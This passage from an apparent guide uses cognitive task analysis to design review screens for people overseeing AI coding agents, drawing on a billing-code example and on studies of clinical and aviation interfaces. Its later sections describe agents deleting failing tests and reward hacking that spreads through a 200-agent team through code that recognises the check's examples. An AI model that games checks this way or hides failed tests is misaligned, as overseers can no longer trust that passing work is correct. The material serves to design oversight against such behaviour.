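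For the billing code, the analyst can use the same kind of test as for selecting reviewers, in which a reviewer judges past changes without knowing their outcomes. This time there are 40 changes, 20 faulty and 20 sound, and a colleague who doesn't know the outcomes either records which cues each change contains. Suppose that the reviewer objects to 20 of the 40 and that each cue happens to appear in 20. The results for five cues might be:

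| Cue | Did the reviewer name it? | Objections, with and without the cue | Faulty changes, with and without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test for a status that needs its own treatment | Yes | 16 and 4 | 15 and 5 |
| The change alters a file unrelated to the request | No | 15 and 5 | 14 and 6 |
| The change is very long | No | 14 and 6 | 10 and 10 |
| The code has very long comments | Yes | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
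| No test for a refund in a later month | No | 10 and 10 | 14 and 6 |

The reviewer objects to 80% of the changes that lack a test for one of the statuses and to 20% of the others, a difference of 60 percentage points. Because every group in this example has 20 changes, this difference equals the correlation between the cue and the decision, 0.6. The correlation between the cue and actual faults is 0.5. The reviewer names this cue, uses it and is right to use it, so it is a strong candidate for the screen.

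The reviewer also makes good use of a cue they did not mention, which is whether unrelated files were changed. The analyst should ask about it in another interview, since the reviewer may be able to explain it once someone points it out. Length influences the reviewer almost as much but has no connection with faults in these changes, so a screen that made it more prominent would probably encourage mistaken objections.

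Including long comments would have been a mistake, because the reviewer named them but doesn't appear to use them, and they don't indicate faults. The missing test for a later refund indicates faults, but the reviewer neither names nor uses it, so the analyst could have discovered this cue only from the outcomes.

Forty changes can reveal only large differences. If 12 of the changes with a cue were faulty and 8 of those without it, chance could easily explain the gap. Cues can also overlap. For example, long changes may alter unrelated files more often, so the analyst should check whether length still influences the reviewer when a change alters no unrelated files. With more cases, a statistical model could separate the effects of several cues at once. The analyst should also repeat the exercise with other reviewers, because they may rely on different cues.

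A cue's value depends on which outputs the analyst includes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a failed check always meant a defect, but a passed check didn't help participants tell correct code from code with a silent defect, because both passed. One participant still assumed that a solution was correct once it had passed the test cases and the check. If the shop's system automatically rejects any change that fails its tests, the analyst should calculate each cue's value using only changes that passed, because reviewers see only those.

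Teams that don't have enough outputs with known outcomes can still compare the cues reviewers name with the cues that predict the reviewers' decisions. The comparison can show, for example, that a reviewer relies on an output's length without realising it, but not whether length is a good cue.

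## Turning the findings into a specification of the reviewer's screen

The analyst at the online shop has collected cues from several developers and checked some of them against past changes. The resulting notes are too long and repetitive for a designer to work from. In ACTA's last step, the analyst combines them into a cognitive demands table, a short list of difficult judgements. The analyst must then decide what the screen should show for each judgement, but ACTA has no procedure for that.

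### The cognitive demands table

Militello and colleagues recommend drawing up the table after interviewing several experts. Much of what people say in an interview has no bearing on the project, so the analyst uses the table to select what does. Analysts can change its headings to suit what they are building. With the standard headings, two rows for the billing function might read:

| Difficult judgement | Why it is difficult | Common errors | Cues and strategies |
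|---|---|---|---|
| Do the tests cover every kind of charge that needs its own treatment? | The green mark looks the same whether the tests cover two statuses or three. | Counting the tests without asking which cases they cover. | The rules have three statuses and the tests use two. Write down the expected cases before opening the tests. |
| Will a refunded charge produce the right bill? | The code handles cancelled charges correctly, so the reviewer has to think of a different case. | Checking only that the code leaves out cancelled charges. | No line creates a credit. Work out one bill by hand. |

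The analyst groups the notes by judgement, so a cue that came up in both the knowledge audit and the simulation interview goes in one row. Where developers described a cue differently, the most specific wording is best. It also helps to add a column recording who mentioned each cue and whether anyone has checked it against outcomes.

Conflicts between interviews become easier to see in the table. Militello and colleagues don't give a rule for resolving them, but the right response depends on the cause:

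- If reviewers disagree about a fact, the analyst can ask someone who knows, as with the program that one reviewer wrongly believed would add the credits.
- If they would take different actions and either would catch the fault, the screen should allow both.
- If they disagree about whether a cue works, the analyst can compare it with the outcomes of past changes.
- If each is right in different circumstances, the row should state the circumstances. A developer who works on the shop's website, where customers pay immediately, may never check the date of a refund, while a developer who works on monthly bills always does.

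The number of reviewers who mentioned a cue is a poor basis for deciding whether the screen should show it. A cue that only one reviewer mentioned may be one that the others overlook, and none of the reviewers mentioned refunds from a later month until the analyst showed them two wrong bills.

### A screen for newborn resuscitation

*Development of a Clinical Interface for a Novel Newborn Resuscitation Device* (Pickup, Lang and colleagues, 2019) used ACTA to specify a touchscreen for staff who resuscitate babies at birth. The device measures the baby's heart rate through a sensor in a hat, so staff don't have to keep stopping to listen with a stethoscope.

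Two experienced doctors provided the task diagram and the knowledge audit in interviews lasting nearly seven hours in total. The researchers then turned the simulation interview into a workshop for 12 nurses, midwives and doctors. Two groups of six worked separately through the same case, in which a baby is born limp and white with a heart rate below 60 beats a minute. They answered ACTA's four questions about each key task and made a cardboard model of the screen they wanted.

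The researchers wrote a cognitive demands table for each of nine difficult tasks. Common errors in assessing the baby included misjudging how much time had passed and relying too much on unreliable equipment. These errors suggest showing the elapsed time and the reliability of the equipment's readings. The staff considered a built-in timer essential, and they wanted sound to convey how reliable the heart-rate reading was.

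One of the two groups wanted the screen to show only the heart rate, with events recorded in the background. The other also wanted the baby's oxygen level and a visible timeline. After hearing both presentations, each person drew their own layout. The researchers divided the screen into 24 areas and counted how many people had put each item in each area. The resulting specification puts the heart rate in the centre and gives it two-thirds of the screen.

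Designers can use a count like this to decide where to put an item, but it doesn't show whether the item helps. The reasons participants gave are more informative. They thought the oxygen level was useful when inserting a breathing tube but might distract less experienced staff from the heart rate. The groups may therefore have had different stages of the resuscitation in mind, and a designer could try showing the oxygen level only at the later stage. Pickup and colleagues had not yet tested the screen, so it isn't clear which group's design would work better.

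### From a difficult judgement to a display requirement

A designer can learn from the cognitive demands table that reviewers overlook missing tests, but still has to decide what to do about it. A display requirement states what the screen must show, for which judgement, and why. It is convenient to write one requirement for each judgement, with the same entries every time. The first one for the billing function might be:

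| Entry | Requirement 1: missing tests |
|---|---|
| Interview answer | "The tests had no refunded charge." |
| Decision | Accept the tests, or ask for another one? |
| Cues | The statuses in the billing rules, and the statuses that the tests use. |
| Where to obtain them | The rules, which the person in charge of billing maintains. The test files, which a program can search. |
| Display | A list of the statuses that need their own treatment, with the relevant tests beside each one. "No test" appears beside any status without one. |
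| What the reviewer can do next | Ask the agent for a test, write one, or record why the function doesn't need it. |
| How to test the requirement | Give reviewers some functions where a missing test matters and some where it doesn't. Count the faults they catch and their mistaken objections, with and without the list. |

Writing down where to obtain each cue shows the analyst early whether the screen can display it. A program can't retrieve a remark a colleague made at lunch, for example. Writing down the next action helps to exclude information the reviewer couldn't act on. To plan the test at this stage, the analyst also has to say what improvement the display should bring.

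The analyst can improve the requirement with evidence from outside the interviews. Because of the two wrong bills, the list should have a separate row for refunds from a later month. The report that counts open orders treats every status except cancelled the same way, so the list shouldn't appear there.

An analyst can use interviews to justify the information on a screen, but usually has to try out several ways of presenting it. The analyst could meet the same need with a warning, or by preventing the developer from merging the function until every status has a test. *Identifying Design Requirements for an Interactive Physiotherapy Dashboard With Decision Support* (Wolf, Morisse and Meister, 2025) started from seven difficult tasks in treating injured musicians and derived five decision requirements, then 49 "design seeds", or ideas for supporting the decisions.

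### The colorectal cancer screening application

*Designing Colorectal Cancer Screening Decision Support* (Militello, Saleem and colleagues, 2016) describes a project that went from interviews to a tested screen. The goal was to help primary care doctors in the United States decide which patients needed a test, and when. In 2012, only 65% of eligible adults were up to date with screening, even though electronic patient records already gave doctors automatic reminders.

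Like reviewers of AI outputs, the doctors had to judge a computer's recommendation. The reminders were sometimes wrong, and they came with no reasons that would help a doctor notice the errors. One doctor had ordered the same test three times because of a reminder, and the specialist clinic had rejected it every time.

The researchers watched 62 patient visits at four sites known for their advanced information technology. They then interviewed seven primary care providers for 60 to 90 minutes each, using a task diagram and difficult incidents or scenarios. The interviews produced six cognitive requirements. Five were about finding and combining information on the patient, including:

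- whether the patient needs routine screening or "surveillance", the closer follow-up given after certain findings;
- the patient's whole history of tests and results;
- how far the patient has got in the screening process, including whether a test that the doctor ordered ever took place;
- any illness or medicine that affects the choice of test, such as a condition that makes anaesthesia riskier.

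The sixth was about reaching a decision together with the patient. Eight further interviews at two other organisations added no new requirements.

Much of the information was already in the record but scattered among progress notes, laboratory results, and reports from specialists and pathologists. Some reports arrived by fax and stayed in a paper folder. Militello reports that doctors often asked patients about their past tests instead of searching the record, although patients' memories were unreliable. The doctors therefore needed a better way to see existing data more than they needed new data.

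The researchers built an application that collects the information and shows it on one screen. A panel at the top left shows whether the patient is in screening or surveillance, which test is due and when. A timeline shows every past test, and the doctor can click on one to read a summary or open the full report. Another panel shows the most recent step, such as a test that the doctor ordered but the clinic hasn't yet scheduled. The screen also shows the guideline and the risk factor behind the recommendation. If a patient mentions that a relative has just developed colon cancer, the doctor can see whether the program has taken that into account.

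At first, the timeline's symbols distinguished normal results from abnormal ones. In the interviews, doctors pointed out that a result can be abnormal without affecting the risk of colorectal cancer. The researchers then used three symbols, for normal results, abnormal results that leave the date of the next test unchanged, and results that change it. These match the decision the doctor has to make. For the same reason, a review screen might distinguish code changes that affect a customer's bill from those that don't, which is more useful than sorting them by size.

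Ten clinicians at one veterans' hospital tried the application. Each worked through two made-up patients with it and two with a simplified copy of the ordinary record, answering ten questions about each patient. The averages were:

| Measure | Application | Ordinary record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 9.15 | 6.95 |
| Time per patient | 187 seconds | 263 seconds |
| Screens opened | 3.5 | 10.5 |
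| Mouse clicks | 15 | 25 |
| Rating of mental effort | 21 | 52 |

All the differences except the one in mouse clicks were statistically significant. They were also large, even though the clinicians used the ordinary record every day and had only watched a short video about the application. However, the researchers had designed the made-up patients around the difficulties that the application was meant to solve. They measured whether clinicians could find and understand the information, not whether they would reject a wrong recommendation.

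The comparison also can't show how much of the benefit came from cognitive task analysis, because nobody designed another new screen without using it. Militello and colleagues point out that none of the four record systems they observed had a timeline like this one, even though the systems' designers had worked closely with doctors. That suggests ordinary user feedback can miss the need for one, although those designers may have had other priorities.

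### Evidence that does not come from the agent

The screening application could draw on laboratory and specialist reports that people had written independently of the reminder. A developer reviewing an agent's change often has less independent evidence. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests are not independent evidence when an AI system writes both the tests and the code. The developer then has to check whether the tests capture what the request meant.

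For each cue, the analyst should therefore record who or what produced it. The billing rules are independent of the agent, and so is the result when the shop's own server runs the function on a real charge. A comment from a second AI model is less dependent on the agent than the agent's own summary, but two models can make the same mistake. The agent's explanation may still help a developer find the relevant lines, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

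The developer can also compare the new function with the original. A diff shows how the code's text changed, but the developer needs to know which results will change too. The shop could run the new function on last month's charges and list the customers whose totals differ from the bills it sent. If 12 of 400 customers had returned goods, the faulty function would give different totals for only those 12. A developer who saw that all 12 had refunds would know where to look, provided the old bills were right.

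The text of the changes still matters, and it may be long. Wang and colleagues found that agents' solutions to a standard set of real software problems were consistently longer than the reference solutions. Besides grouping lines that only rename things, the screen can list separately any files unrelated to the request. One of the shop's reviewers used such files as a cue without realising it.

The finished code doesn't show everything the agent did. An agent might write a refund test, see it fail and delete it before submitting the change. The diff would contain no trace of the test, but a log kept by the system that runs the agent's commands would record it. Few developers would read the whole log, so the screen should pick out the actions that matter to the reviewer's judgement, such as deleting a test or opening live customer data. If the agent has already altered customers' records,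 rejecting its code won't restore them, so the reviewer needs to respond differently.

### What to leave out

*Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* sorts the information in the screening project by how often doctors need it. They always need the patient's screening mode and the date of the next test, sometimes need the history of past tests, and only occasionally need guidelines or details of other illnesses. The screen can therefore show the mode and date immediately and keep the rest a click away.

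In AI review, how often reviewers need a piece of information is only a rough guide to how prominent it should be, because a rare cue may be the only sign of a serious fault. The missing refund test should be prominent even if most changes have no such gap. The screen can make a rare cue stand out by showing it only when it applies.

The screen shouldn't highlight long comments or the length of a change, since neither indicated faults in the shop's past changes. It should also leave out the AI system's confidence score, unless the designer has checked that the score tends to be lower when the system is wrong.

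### Vibe-GUIDE

Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, built a screen to help developers understand a project while an agent changes it. The screen displays the project as a graph of about eight modules, named for what they do and joined by labelled arrows. A module blinks while the agent is working on it and stays highlighted after a change. The researchers took their four requirements from earlier studies instead of interviews. The graph had to:

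- organise the project by what the software does;
- stay up to date as the agent changes the code;
- let developers direct the agent by editing the graph;
- show more detail about whatever the developer is working on.

The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to work on three tasks with either the graph or only a chat window. Both groups understood the features they had built about equally well, with median scores of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16. Each group earned 44 points in total, but the developers with the graph earned more of theirs for knowing how components were related (37, compared with 27) and fewer for knowing exactly where the code was (7, compared with 17). They also slowed down less on the later tasks, but the groups were small and the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

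Developers used the graph mainly to look at the project. They made 43 of their 47 requests to the agent through the chat, and one developer made the other four by editing the graph. To check the agent's work, they wanted diffs, as well as tests that the agent couldn't see. All eight admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Every solution in both groups passed its tests, so the experiment can't show whether the graph would help anyone catch a fault.

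If Chou and colleagues had interviewed developers about how they check an agent's work, they might have learned of the need for diffs and independent tests before building the screen. Research literature is a good source of general qualities, such as keeping a display up to date, but designers are less likely to learn from it which evidence a particular reviewer needs when deciding.

### Asking reviewers to design the screen

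A designer could ask reviewers what they want instead of interviewing them about cues. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops in which 12 people with experience grading students' work said what they wanted. They first checked an AI system's grades for 82 answers, with less than 15 seconds for each. Most began by regrading everything themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

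All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers, and three wanted to see how certain the AI system was. Some wanted explanations of the grades. One group added a chatbot with a human name, another added a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good, and a third added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other graders. The researchers warn that a human-like AI system might make reviewers more biased.

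The workshops helped show how the screen might affect the way people work. Two groups left out accept and reject buttons for individual answers because these would encourage people to grade everything again. A designer could easily miss this effect after an ACTA interview, which concentrates on difficult judgements. The participants also cared about having a clear role and worthwhile work, which matters because a bored reviewer may well stop checking.

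However, people can ask for a feature without knowing whether it would help them find errors. The graders planned to concentrate on answers with no points or full points because they expected the AI system to do worse there, but they had never used AI for grading. The researchers did not measure how many wrong grades the graders caught. It therefore seems best to establish the cues through ACTA and past outcomes first, then ask reviewers to help with the layout. The screening researchers did something similar by asking doctors about difficult cases and showing them a draft of the screen in the same interview.

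### Starting from goals

The engineer Mica Endsley developed goal-directed task analysis to find out what people such as pilots need to know to stay aware of a changing situation. The analyst asks experts about their main goals, divides these into smaller goals, and lists the decisions each one involves. For every decision, the analyst asks what the person would ideally need to know, whether or not current equipment provides it. The answers fall into three levels: what the person must perceive, what it means, and what is likely to happen next.

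In the billing review, one goal is to charge customers correctly, and one decision is whether the function handles refunds. The developer must perceive that the rules require a credit and that no line of code creates one. They must understand that the function will charge for returned goods and foresee that customers will receive wrong bills at the end of the month.

The two methods would produce different lists. An ACTA analyst follows up only the steps that experts call difficult. The shop's best reviewer didn't mark recalling the billing rules as difficult, so the analyst might leave the rules off the screen. Goal-directed task analysis would list the rules because the decision depends on them, and newcomers would benefit. But the full list can become very long, and it doesn't show which items people overlook or misread.

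The screening researchers used decision-centred design, which *Healthcare information systems* contrasts with comprehensive analysis because it focuses on difficult activities where better support could make a substantial difference. This focus is a sensible way to start when time is short. Goal-directed task analysis is more attractive when a reviewer watches many agents at once, because their main difficulty may be keeping track of the whole situation. For the billing screen, the analyst can use ACTA to choose what to emphasise and then go through the reviewer's goals to check that nothing basic is missing.

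### Three more requirements for the billing screen

The analyst can now write the remaining requirements in the same form as the one for missing tests:

| Entry | Requirement 2: a refunded charge | Requirement 3: where credits come from | Requirement 4: the agent's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview answer | "I take one refunded charge and work out the bill by hand." | One reviewer would merge the function, believing that another program adds the credits. | "The summary says 'all', but the code mentions only one status." |
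| Decision | Is the bill right, or should the function go back? | Must this function create the credit itself? | Can I rely on the claim that the function handles all statuses? |
| Cues | The total that the rules require, and the total that the function produces. | The program that creates credits for monthly bills. | The claim, and the function's result for each status. |
| Where to obtain them | The reviewer's own calculation. A run of the function on the shop's server. | The person in charge of billing. A search of the code for places that create credits. | The agent's summary. Runs of the function on the shop's server. |
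| Display | The reviewer chooses a charge and enters the total they expect. The function's total then appears beside it. | A sentence beside the code says where credits come from, who confirmed this and when. | The summary appears after the reviewer has opened the code. Each claim has a result beside it, or the words "not checked". |
| What the reviewer can do next | Try another charge, or send the function back with the failing example. | Ask the person in charge of billing, or send the function back. | Run the missing check, or ask the agent to correct the claim. |
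| How to test the requirement | Compare how many reviewers find the missing credit with and without this control. | Use some functions that must create a credit and some that needn't. Count the wrong decisions on each. | Show the same faulty and sound changes with the summary first or last, and compare the verdicts. |

The second requirement is that the reviewer enter a total before seeing the function's answer, because a plausible number might influence the calculation. For the customer whose bill the developer worked out by hand, the reviewer would enter $100 and the function would return $140. This control works well beside the list of missing tests, since a reviewer who sees "No test" next to refunds can test a refund immediately.

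The sentence in the third requirement could do harm if it became outdated, because reviewers would have little reason to question it. It therefore needs a name and a date. Reviewers who already know where credits come from lose only a moment reading it.

The fourth requirement has the weakest support because it rests on a cue that the analyst marked as a hypothesis. The shop should test it on a simple mock-up before paying for the full version, and again whenever the agent changes.

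Before handing the requirements to a designer, the analyst should go through each one with the developer whose answer prompted it, using a rough drawing of the screen. The developer may notice a case that never came up in the interviews, such as a customer who returned only two of the five items on a charge.

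## Specifying a screen when nobody has practised judgement

The requirements for the billing screen came from developers who had spent years learning how the shop's bills go wrong. Some review tasks have no such experts, because the work is new or because reviewers rarely learn which of their decisions were right. Reviewers can then offer little in answer to ACTA's questions about past examples. An analyst can still specify a screen, but has to find the cues somewhere other than in an expert's memory.

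### The envisioned-world problem

In the 1990s, planners in the United States and Europe proposed letting pilots choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with complex machines, wanted to know what these controllers would need, but no controller had ever done the job. In *Anticipating the effects of technological change* (2000), they asked how studies of today's work can guide the design of a new system that will change how people work, which skills make someone an expert, and how things go wrong. Miller and Feigh (2019) quote this question in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*.

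Researchers call this the envisioned-world problem. Miller and Feigh list four difficulties that Woods and Dekker identified:

- People picture the future work in several different ways.
- Each picture leaves out much of what the work will involve.
- A picture may have no basis in research on how such changes affect people, or may contradict it.
- Supporters of the new system are too confident that it will have the effects they predict and no others.

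If the analyst asks experienced developers what they would need to supervise 200 agents, one may imagine reading samples of the agents' code and another a wall of green and red lights. Their answers will differ because they are describing different jobs, and neither developer has learned what is hard about either job.

The problem also affects tasks that do have experts, because a new tool changes the task it was meant to support. Miller and Feigh mention electronic health records, which increased the time doctors spent entering data and interfered with their conversations with patients. When designers build the technology first, people develop workarounds for the parts that don't fit their work.

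The billing screen could have this effect too. One of the best reviewers writes down the cases they expect before opening the tests. Once the screen lists every status with its tests, that reviewer may stop doing so, and newcomers may never learn to. The agent might also start writing a test for every status, even if the tests check nothing useful, so "No test" would never appear. The analyst interviewed people who worked without the list, so the interviews can't show how people will work with it. The shop should repeat some of the interviews after a month or two of use and check which cues still indicate faults.

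### What interviews yield while practice is still forming

Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. As Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) report in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, all of them used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers didn't define oversight. They asked what each developer did before, during and after an agent's work, and grouped the answers into four forms:

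- *control in advance*, such as setting permissions, listing what the agent must never delete and writing standing instructions;
- *planning with the agent*, such as agreeing on an approach, splitting the task into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial lines of code themselves;
- *monitoring in real time*, by watching the agent's actions and stopping it if necessary;
- *review afterwards*, by reading the changes, running tests and asking for corrections.

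The developers split up tasks partly because small results are easier to check, so some of the reviewer's work happens before there is any output. They seldom watched agents in real time, and noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent didn't recover after a correction midway, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. For that developer, a button for restarting with an edited request would be more useful than a pause button.

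The interviews are a much weaker source of cues. One developer read and approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Both may be right for their own work, but neither account included a record of the faults that got through. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that their questions about before, during and after shaped the four forms. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft. Most of the tasks were small, so real-time monitoring could matter more in longer ones.

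The 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* in August and September 2026 had used agents for a median of 12 months. They rated how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities only about 2%. If developers had learned from experience which activities need close supervision, their ratings would probably depend more on the activity. An analyst who interviewed three of them could easily mistake their personal habits for the demands of the job.

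Of these developers, 69% thought that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a destructive command or connecting to an outside service. Such actions may leave no trace in the code, and only 20% of all the developers kept or audited a log of them.

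Developers who were aware of the risks did not review agents' actions more carefully before approving them. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be reasonable. Still, an analyst shouldn't assume that the reviewers who talk most knowledgeably about risk also check most carefully.

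Reviewers' preferences are also unsettled. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 software engineers before designing an agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Shukla and colleagues point out that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while, and that they change their minds as they gain trust or run into mistakes. A preference for milestones also does not specify what the screen should show at each one.

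### Whether reviewers' shortcuts belong in the specification

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers took when reviewing finished work. An analyst could respond to each by working out when it would mislead the reviewer and what the screen could add:

| Shortcut | When it misleads | What the screen could add |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent did something else. | Logged actions that the plan didn't mention |
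| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The tests leave out a case that matters. | The cases that the tests cover, and who wrote the tests |
| Skim the output, explanations and summary | The fault looks ordinary. | Lines and actions that involve a known risk, placed first |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The reviewer wouldn't recognise a fault. | A way to pass the change to a colleague who knows the subject |

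The argument for including shortcuts is that people will use them whatever the specification says. Dhanorkar and colleagues see them as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. A screen designed for someone who reads everything would not help reviewers choose what to skip. Shortcuts are also an accepted part of expert work. Fire commanders, for example, recognise a type of fire without comparing every option.

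One of the Microsoft interviewees went further, saying that nobody would need to read the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured exactly what the product manager or designer wanted. The reasoning is sound, but the condition is hard to meet. At the shop, somebody would have had to think of testing for a refund in a later month before two wrong bills showed that the test was needed.

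The main objection is that nobody knows how often these shortcuts fail. Fire commanders learned theirs from fires whose outcomes they saw, whereas the interviews show only that developers use theirs. The developers' own accounts give some reason to doubt the shortcuts. One estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons for doing something 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". A third gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, although both could have made the same mistake.

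Putting a shortcut on the screen also gives it official approval. If the shop displays the agent's plan with a tick beside each step, a developer who used to read the code may decide the ticks are enough. The researchers disagreed at first about whether these practices were risky shortcuts or ways of coping.

On balance, an analyst should record the shortcuts reviewers take, but require the screen to include information that would show when those shortcuts fail. Reading the plan instead of the log is more reasonable if the screen shows where the two differ. Passing tests are better evidence when the reviewer can see which cases they cover. But no display can make up for not knowing the language, so when reviewers trust output on an unfamiliar subject, the screen can only make it easy to find someone who knows it.

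### A team of agents that copy each other's cheating

The shop's next project has no experts. In this constructed example, 200 agents convert the shop's old programs to a new payment system. Each agent takes one program and submits the result to an automatic check, which accepts or rejects it. The agents can read each other's submissions. One supervisor can inspect an agent, pause it or stop the whole team. An agent can cheat by writing code that recognises the examples in the check and returns the expected answers without converting the program.

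*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) showed that cheating can spread through such a team. The study covered 17 experiments with six leading AI models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, and the agents continued to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

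The last two figures suggest that a cheating neighbour is a strong cue. Suppose that 50 of the shop's 200 agents have a cheating neighbour and that the same rates apply. About 22 of the 50 would cheat, and about 3 of the other 150. A supervisor who inspected 20 agents at random would find two or three cheats on average, compared with about nine if all 20 had cheating neighbours. But the supervisor has to catch one cheat before knowing which agents have a cheating neighbour, and the shop's rates could be quite different from those in the experiments.

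Some AI review tasks may have no experts. The analyst can still begin by studying the system's goals, working through scenarios, staging an incident with people from similar jobs, or training people until some become good at the task.

### Deriving needs from goals and functions

In *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Human Interface Requirements*, Roth and Mumaw (1995) developed a method for designing screens for advanced process plants that had no close equivalent. The method builds on the work of the engineer Jens Rasmussen. The analyst starts from the plant's goals, works out which functions achieve them, and then identifies how each function can be carried out. Work domain analysis, also from Rasmussen's work, describes the system under control without assuming any particular worker, tool or task. An analyst can do much of this with design documents and engineers who know the system,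 so it doesn't require anyone who has already done the job.

Miller and Feigh recommend starting with the work because most of its current constraints will probably still apply in the future. They were designing support for human spaceflight, where some constraints will be new. On a Mars mission, for example, messages to Earth will take minutes to arrive. The analyst can list both the existing and the new constraints before anyone chooses a screen.

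At the shop, the analyst asks why the team of agents exists, and the answer is to move to the new payment system without charging any customer the wrong amount. The next question is what has to happen for that to succeed. For each function, the analyst then asks how the supervisor would know that it was failing:

| Function | What the supervisor needs to know | Where to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure that accepted programs work | Whether each program handles payments that the agents have never seen | A second set of tests, which the agents can't read |
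| Stop cheats from spreading | Which agents have read a cheat, even one that the check rejected | A log of the submissions each agent opened |
| Undo accepted work if necessary | Which other programs rely on a suspect one | A search of the shop's code |

A developer used to working with one agent would have little reason to mention who has read what. The analyst includes rejected cheats because Vaid found that rejection gave little protection. The record also has to stay with an agent when it moves to another task, because agents kept the habit when they moved.

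Such a list can be thorough, but a designer can't use it to predict which items a supervisor will overlook or misunderstand. With 200 agents, even three items each would make 600 things to watch. The analysis can also take a long time. In *One Work Analysis, Two Domains*, Cummings, Tappan and Mikkelsen (2013) mention extensive interviews, observations and document reviews, and look for a way to reuse one analysis in a second field. An analyst with a few weeks could cover only the functions whose failure would do the most harm.

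### Working through scenarios

An analyst can shorten the list by asking what the supervisor would need at each point in a particular story. Hybrid cognitive task analysis does this for systems that don't exist yet. It was the subject of *Generating Requirements for Futuristic Heterogeneous Unmanned Systems*, which Nehme, Scott, Cummings and Furusho published in 2006. Their example was a person supervising several different kinds of unmanned vehicle at once. The analyst starts with a description of a scenario and the person's main goals, then takes four steps:

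1. Divide the scenario into phases and list the person's tasks in each one.
2. Draw a flow diagram of the events, tasks and decisions, showing what depends on what.
3. List what the person must perceive, understand and expect at each stage.
4. Draw a "decision ladder" for each critical decision. This traces the decision from the first sign that something needs attention, through working out what is happening and choosing a response, to carrying it out.

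The result is a set of information and display requirements that the analyst can trace to a task or decision. In the shop's scenario, agent 37's program passes the automatic check but fails on a payment from the second set of tests. Twelve other agents have already read its code. The critical decision is whether to pause only agent 37 or the other twelve as well.

The bottom of the ladder is an alert, which should name the payment that failed. The supervisor then has to work out whether the agent cheated or made an honest mistake. The screen can help by showing the agent's code beside the examples in the automatic check, because code that cheats this way would contain the answers to those examples. Next, the supervisor has to judge how far the cheat may have spread, which requires a list of what the twelve agents have submitted since they read the code. To choose a response, the supervisor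 also needs to know what a pause would disrupt, such as how many other programs would have to wait.

The method's main weakness is that the analyst invented all of this. The scenario begins with a failed test, but a cheat that passed both sets of tests would trigger no alert, and the supervisor would never reach the first rung of the ladder. The analyst should therefore write a second scenario with no alert and ask what a supervisor could have noticed during the previous hour. Even then, the ladder may leave out whatever makes these decisions difficult, because nobody has made them under pressure.

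### Staging a future incident

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, found some of those difficulties by having practitioners try the future job. Controllers, pilots and other aviation staff helped them devise incidents that could happen under the proposed rules. They then brought in a pilot, an airline dispatcher and four different controllers, who had nearly 14 years' experience on average. These participants studied mocked-up pages from future rule books and gathered around a still picture of a future radar display, which they could draw on. The researchers set no strict time limit because they wanted to hear as many possible developments and solutions as they could.

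In one incident, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after its pilot had announced a climb. One controller wanted to take control of all the approaching aircraft, but another predicted a "mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have swamped the controllers with messages. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same space. Warning other pilots would have helped little, since nobody knew where the silent aircraft was heading. The group could not agree and left the pilots to deal with the situation themselves.

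Dekker and Woods concluded that a controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify it and too many aircraft to manage, while one who waits for evidence has little time to act. An alarm doesn't solve this, because its designer has to choose a threshold, and the alarm tends to sound too early or too late. They recommend a continuous display of how much effort the automation needs to keep the situation under control, so that the controller can look into a problem before taking over.

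A still picture and fake rule books were enough to reveal this dilemma. Dekker and Woods argue that a study of a future job is valid to the extent that it uses problems the job will involve and participants with real expertise. ACTA's designers similarly concluded that a challenging scenario mattered more than a realistic one in simulation interviews.

Nobody at the shop has supervised 200 agents, but one engineer looks after hundreds of servers and an investigator traces groups of fake customer accounts. The analyst shows them a rough map of the agents and stages the incident with agent 37. The engineer would isolate the twelve agents at once, as with any fault that might spread. The investigator would leave them running for a while to see which of them copy the cheat, because stopping them would hide the connections.

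The controllers faced much the same dilemma, and it suggests a control missing from both the list of functions and the decision ladder. The supervisor could let the twelve agents keep working but hold back their submissions so that no other agent can read them. This would give the supervisor time to collect evidence without letting the cheat spread further.

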